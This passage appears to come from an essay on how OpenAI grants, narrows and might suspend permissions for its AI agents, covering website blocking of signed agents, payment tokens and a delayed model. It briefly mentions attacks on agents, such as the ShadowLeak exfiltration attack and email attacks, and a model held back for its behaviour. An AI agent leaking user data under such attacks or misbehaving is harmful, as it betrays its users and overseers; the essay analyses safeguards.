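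For now, American websites have to rely more on technical blocks than on hacking law, and those blocks work best against agents that identify themselves. A website can easily refuse a signed request, but it has much more trouble spotting an agent that works in someone's own Chrome window with that person's cookies. If many websites refuse signed agents, users may switch to agents that are harder to recognise, and the websites will know less about their visitors. Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity company Trua, told Smalley that blocking "just delays the inevitable" and that verified identity tokens would be better. His company would benefit from such tokens, but his point about blocking is sound.

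### Narrowing a permission for safety

OpenAI has responded to attacks by narrowing what its agents can do, but the known restrictions are small. After Radware's ShadowLeak attack in 2025, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. It may also have given Atlas's agent a separate clipboard in response to attacks, although it gave no reason for the change. Few users would miss what either change removed, and the agents could still read email, browse and click.

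The cloud browser's early ban on signing in took away something that users of ChatGPT agent had relied on. OpenAI lifted the ban within seven weeks. It never explained why it had imposed the ban, which may have been a precaution or may only have meant that the feature wasn't ready. If it was a precaution, its removal is a good example of how hard it is to keep a limit that users dislike.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, so it will accept a commercial cost for safety. But no customer had built anything on that model, and delaying a release is much easier than taking back something people already use. This is a good reason to grant new permissions slowly.

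OpenAI may have suspended a permission for safety at other times without saying so. It can briefly turn off a feature on its own servers, and users might take this for an ordinary fault. OpenAI's ability to undo a bad step would be more credible if it announced in advance what would make it suspend a permission and which parts it would suspend first. For instance, after a new email attack, it could stop dots from writing to unfamiliar addresses for a day but let them keep reading and drafting, which most users would hardly notice.

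Wallet in its present form is fairly easy to suspend. Each payment token covers one purchase, so if OpenAI or a card network stopped the service, there would be no ongoing authority to cancel, and customers could pay for their orders themselves. OpenAI plans to allow purchases without approval later, and these would be harder to stop. Someone who has told a dot to reorder pet food every month may not find out about a suspension until the food runs out.
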